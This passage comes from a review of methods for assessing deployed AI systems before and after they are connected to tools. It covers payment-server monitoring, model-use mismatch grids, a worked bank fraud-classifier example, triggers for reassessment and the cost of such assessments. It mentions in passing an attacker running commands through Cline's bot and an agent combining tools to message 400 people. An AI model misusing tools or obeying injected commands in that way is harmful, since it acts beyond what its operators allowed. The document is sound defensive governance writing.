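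The results, such as the rapid growth in servers that can make payments, give a regulator early warning, which can come months ahead, and a reason to ask particular companies for interviews or data. For example, a Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, about four months before Anthropic offered a ready-made calendar tool and eight months before OpenAI did. Surveys of companies give more precise results but take longer.

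Monitoring can't show whether a particular bank has connected a payment tool, and it misses private tools altogether. A browser can also make payments without counting as a payment tool. Stein recorded each server's tools only once, so the data wouldn't include payment functions added later. Stein expects the method to stop being useful if agents begin to build their own tools as they need them.

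### Whether the model is good enough for its use

In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) propose that before building a system, a team should compare the performance it can realistically expect with the performance the use requires. For example, moderately accurate speech recognition is good enough for voicemail but not for court transcripts.

The method draws on 774 cases. The paper's introduction describes them all as cases of real-world algorithmic harm, but only 261 are. Another 64 are common applications, and 449 are industry case studies. The method uses seven three-by-three grids. Three compare expected performance with the performance required, the severity of errors, and the importance of equal results for different groups. The other four help a team judge data quality, missing information, tolerance for errors, and how easily people can detect and correct errors.

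The fraud classifier shows how the required performance can change while the model stays the same. At the costs used earlier, catching 900 frauds a day saves the bank $180,000, which would cover up to 36,000 needless $5 holds but only 600 needless $300 freezes. The classifier raises 4,995 wrong flags a day, well within the limit for holds but more than eight times the limit for freezes.

The method can catch the switch from a hold to a freeze if the team repeats the comparison for the new use. The grid on detecting and correcting errors might also prompt the team to ask how quickly staff can lift a freeze. But the team has to know the use in advance. Saxena and colleagues excluded deliberate misuse, and their grids have no step for tracing credentials or finding other programs that read the score. Better performance wouldn't have protected Cline from an attacker who could run commands through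 its bot.

### The fraud classifier assessed twice

An assessment of accuracy alone can be short. The classifier finds 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate payments, and about 15% of its flags are correct.

For the second assessment, suppose the bank has made several of the connections described earlier. A flag freezes the account within a second. Ten employees review the freezes afterwards, and the support team can lift 100 an hour. The flags also go to other banks and into the next training set.

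| What the bank examines | What it finds | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | A flag locks a customer out before anyone reviews it | Hold the payment instead |
| Permissions | The freezing program has no limit on how many accounts it can freeze | Cap freezes per hour |
| Downstream users | The lending team reads the score log, and other banks refuse customers on the shared list | Restrict the log and stop sharing unconfirmed flags |
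| Loops | Engineers label every flagged payment as fraud, including 4,995 legitimate ones a day | Use labels from a random sample of released payments |
| Reviewers | Each reviewer has about 49 seconds per case | Ask customers about flagged payments first |

None of these findings appears in the first assessment, although the second still needs its error rates.

Combining the findings shows that the support team's capacity limits the benefit of better reviewing. The team can lift 2,400 freezes a day. If reviewers catch 31% of the 4,995 mistaken freezes, support can lift all 1,548 that they catch, but 3,447 honest customers stay locked out because a reviewer confirmed the freeze. Once reviewers catch more than about 48%, support is at capacity and any further improvement only lengthens the queue. A bank that then responded to complaints by training its reviewers further could spend a lot of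 money without releasing any more customers each day.

The permissions finding is easier to address. On an ordinary day, the program freezes about 246 accounts an hour on average. The faulty update in the earlier example would raise this to about 2,100. If the program stopped and called an engineer after 300 freezes in an hour, it would stop the faulty update's freezes in about nine minutes. Because traffic has peaks, the bank would need a higher cap for busy hours.

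The lending team is the hardest to find. A questionnaire to the fraud team wouldn't reveal it, because the fraud team doesn't know that the lending team uses the scores. The bank would have to check which accounts have read the score log, then ask their owners why.

### What should trigger a new assessment

Roy and colleagues treat readiness as a property of the whole configuration, including the prompts, screening rules and permissions. On that view, an approval applies only to the configuration that the assessors examined. A company can't repeat the full exercise after every edit, but some changes clearly justify it:

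- An output triggers a new action, or one that is harder to reverse.
- Another team, company or model starts using the output.
- The system gets a new tool, data source or credential, or an existing credential gets a wider scope.
- Strangers can now write text that a language model reads.
- The company removes a guardrail or a human check.
- A new model replaces the old one, since it may combine the existing tools in new ways.

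Smaller changes may need only a new calculation. For instance, if the bank lowers its threshold or the number of payments doubles, it can work out how many more flags its reviewers and support staff will receive.

Software can detect many of these changes. A program could compare an agent's current tools with the approved list each day and disable any additions until someone reviews them. It couldn't detect a change outside the company, such as a supplier updating a model without announcing it or another bank deciding to treat a flag as proof. Such changes are a good reason to follow Stix and colleagues and also reassess at fixed intervals.

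### Evidence that assessment prevents harm

Nobody appears to have shown that any of these methods reduces harm in deployed systems. The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework paper acknowledges that the framework has had no empirical evaluation. Saxena and colleagues tried their grids on six case studies and call the assessment preliminary. Doshi and colleagues report a result from a formal model, and Roy and colleagues report one from an experiment. Stein describes how monitoring could inform regulators but gives no example of a harm it prevented. The audits in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* found real problems, which is probably a necessary step, but the findings help only if the institutions act on them.

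Related fields have a similar gap. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) found many sophisticated systems for screening security alerts but little evidence that they stay effective in real operations.

Evaluators can measure harm from a connected system directly. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which an algorithm supported some child protection workers' decisions. Access to the algorithm reduced children's hospital admissions for injury by 21%. The workers didn't follow its predictions mechanically, and the researchers estimate that workers and algorithm together would do better than full automation. Testing the algorithm's accuracy couldn't have established any of this. But the trial evaluated one tool and its users, and doesn't show that an affordance audit or STPA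 would have made them safer.

A trial of an assessment method would need to be large. Suppose 2% of deployments cause a serious incident each year and an assessment halves that. Researchers would need about 2,300 deployments with the assessment and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No ordinary company has that many, though a regulator or a large cloud provider might. Researchers could also use fewer deployments if they measured something more common, such as wrongful freezes.

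### Cost, combinations and access to the model

Cost is the most practical objection. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* calls it the binding constraint on STPA, and the Singapore framework describes customised assessments of every agent as unsustainable. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses language models to do some of the repetitive work. This should save time, but tools of this kind have hazards, including the unlogged calls and unresolved errors described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* The audits in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* were cheap, but the paper attributes this to experience from several hundred earlier audits, which a first-time assessor lacks.

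The expense is easy to justify for the bank, which loses almost $1.5 million more each day with freezes than with holds, but harder to justify for a bot that can only add labels. Assessors could separate the two cases with a short screening that covers what the output can change, whether someone can undo the change, and who else can influence or use the system. If the screening confirms that the bot can only choose from a fixed list of labels, the assessment can probably stop there.

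The number of possible combinations is a deeper problem, since 200 tools form 19,900 pairs. Grouping the tools into 13 capabilities leaves only 78 pairs, but it can hide the combination that matters. The username lookup and the messaging tool from the earlier example could both count as "other programmatic interfaces", in which case the pair that let an agent write to 400 people would not be among the 78. Working backwards from a harm helps more, because an analyst who starts with a leaked private email needs to trace only what can reach the email tool. However, this method covers only losses that somebody has thought of, so it could miss an unfamiliar kind of harm.

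Deployers often lack access to the model itself, but they control much of what determines the harm. The bank can measure its classifier's errors on its own payments, limit the freezing program and count its reviewers without seeing the training data. Roy and colleagues' tests likewise need only inputs and outputs. Sharkey and colleagues point out that, for a general model, such tests can show that a system is able to do something but can't conclusively show that it isn't. A deployer that can't rule out a dangerous ability can still withhold the credential needed to use it. It can't learn on its own that a supplier has changed the model, so it should make advance notice of updates a condition of the contract.
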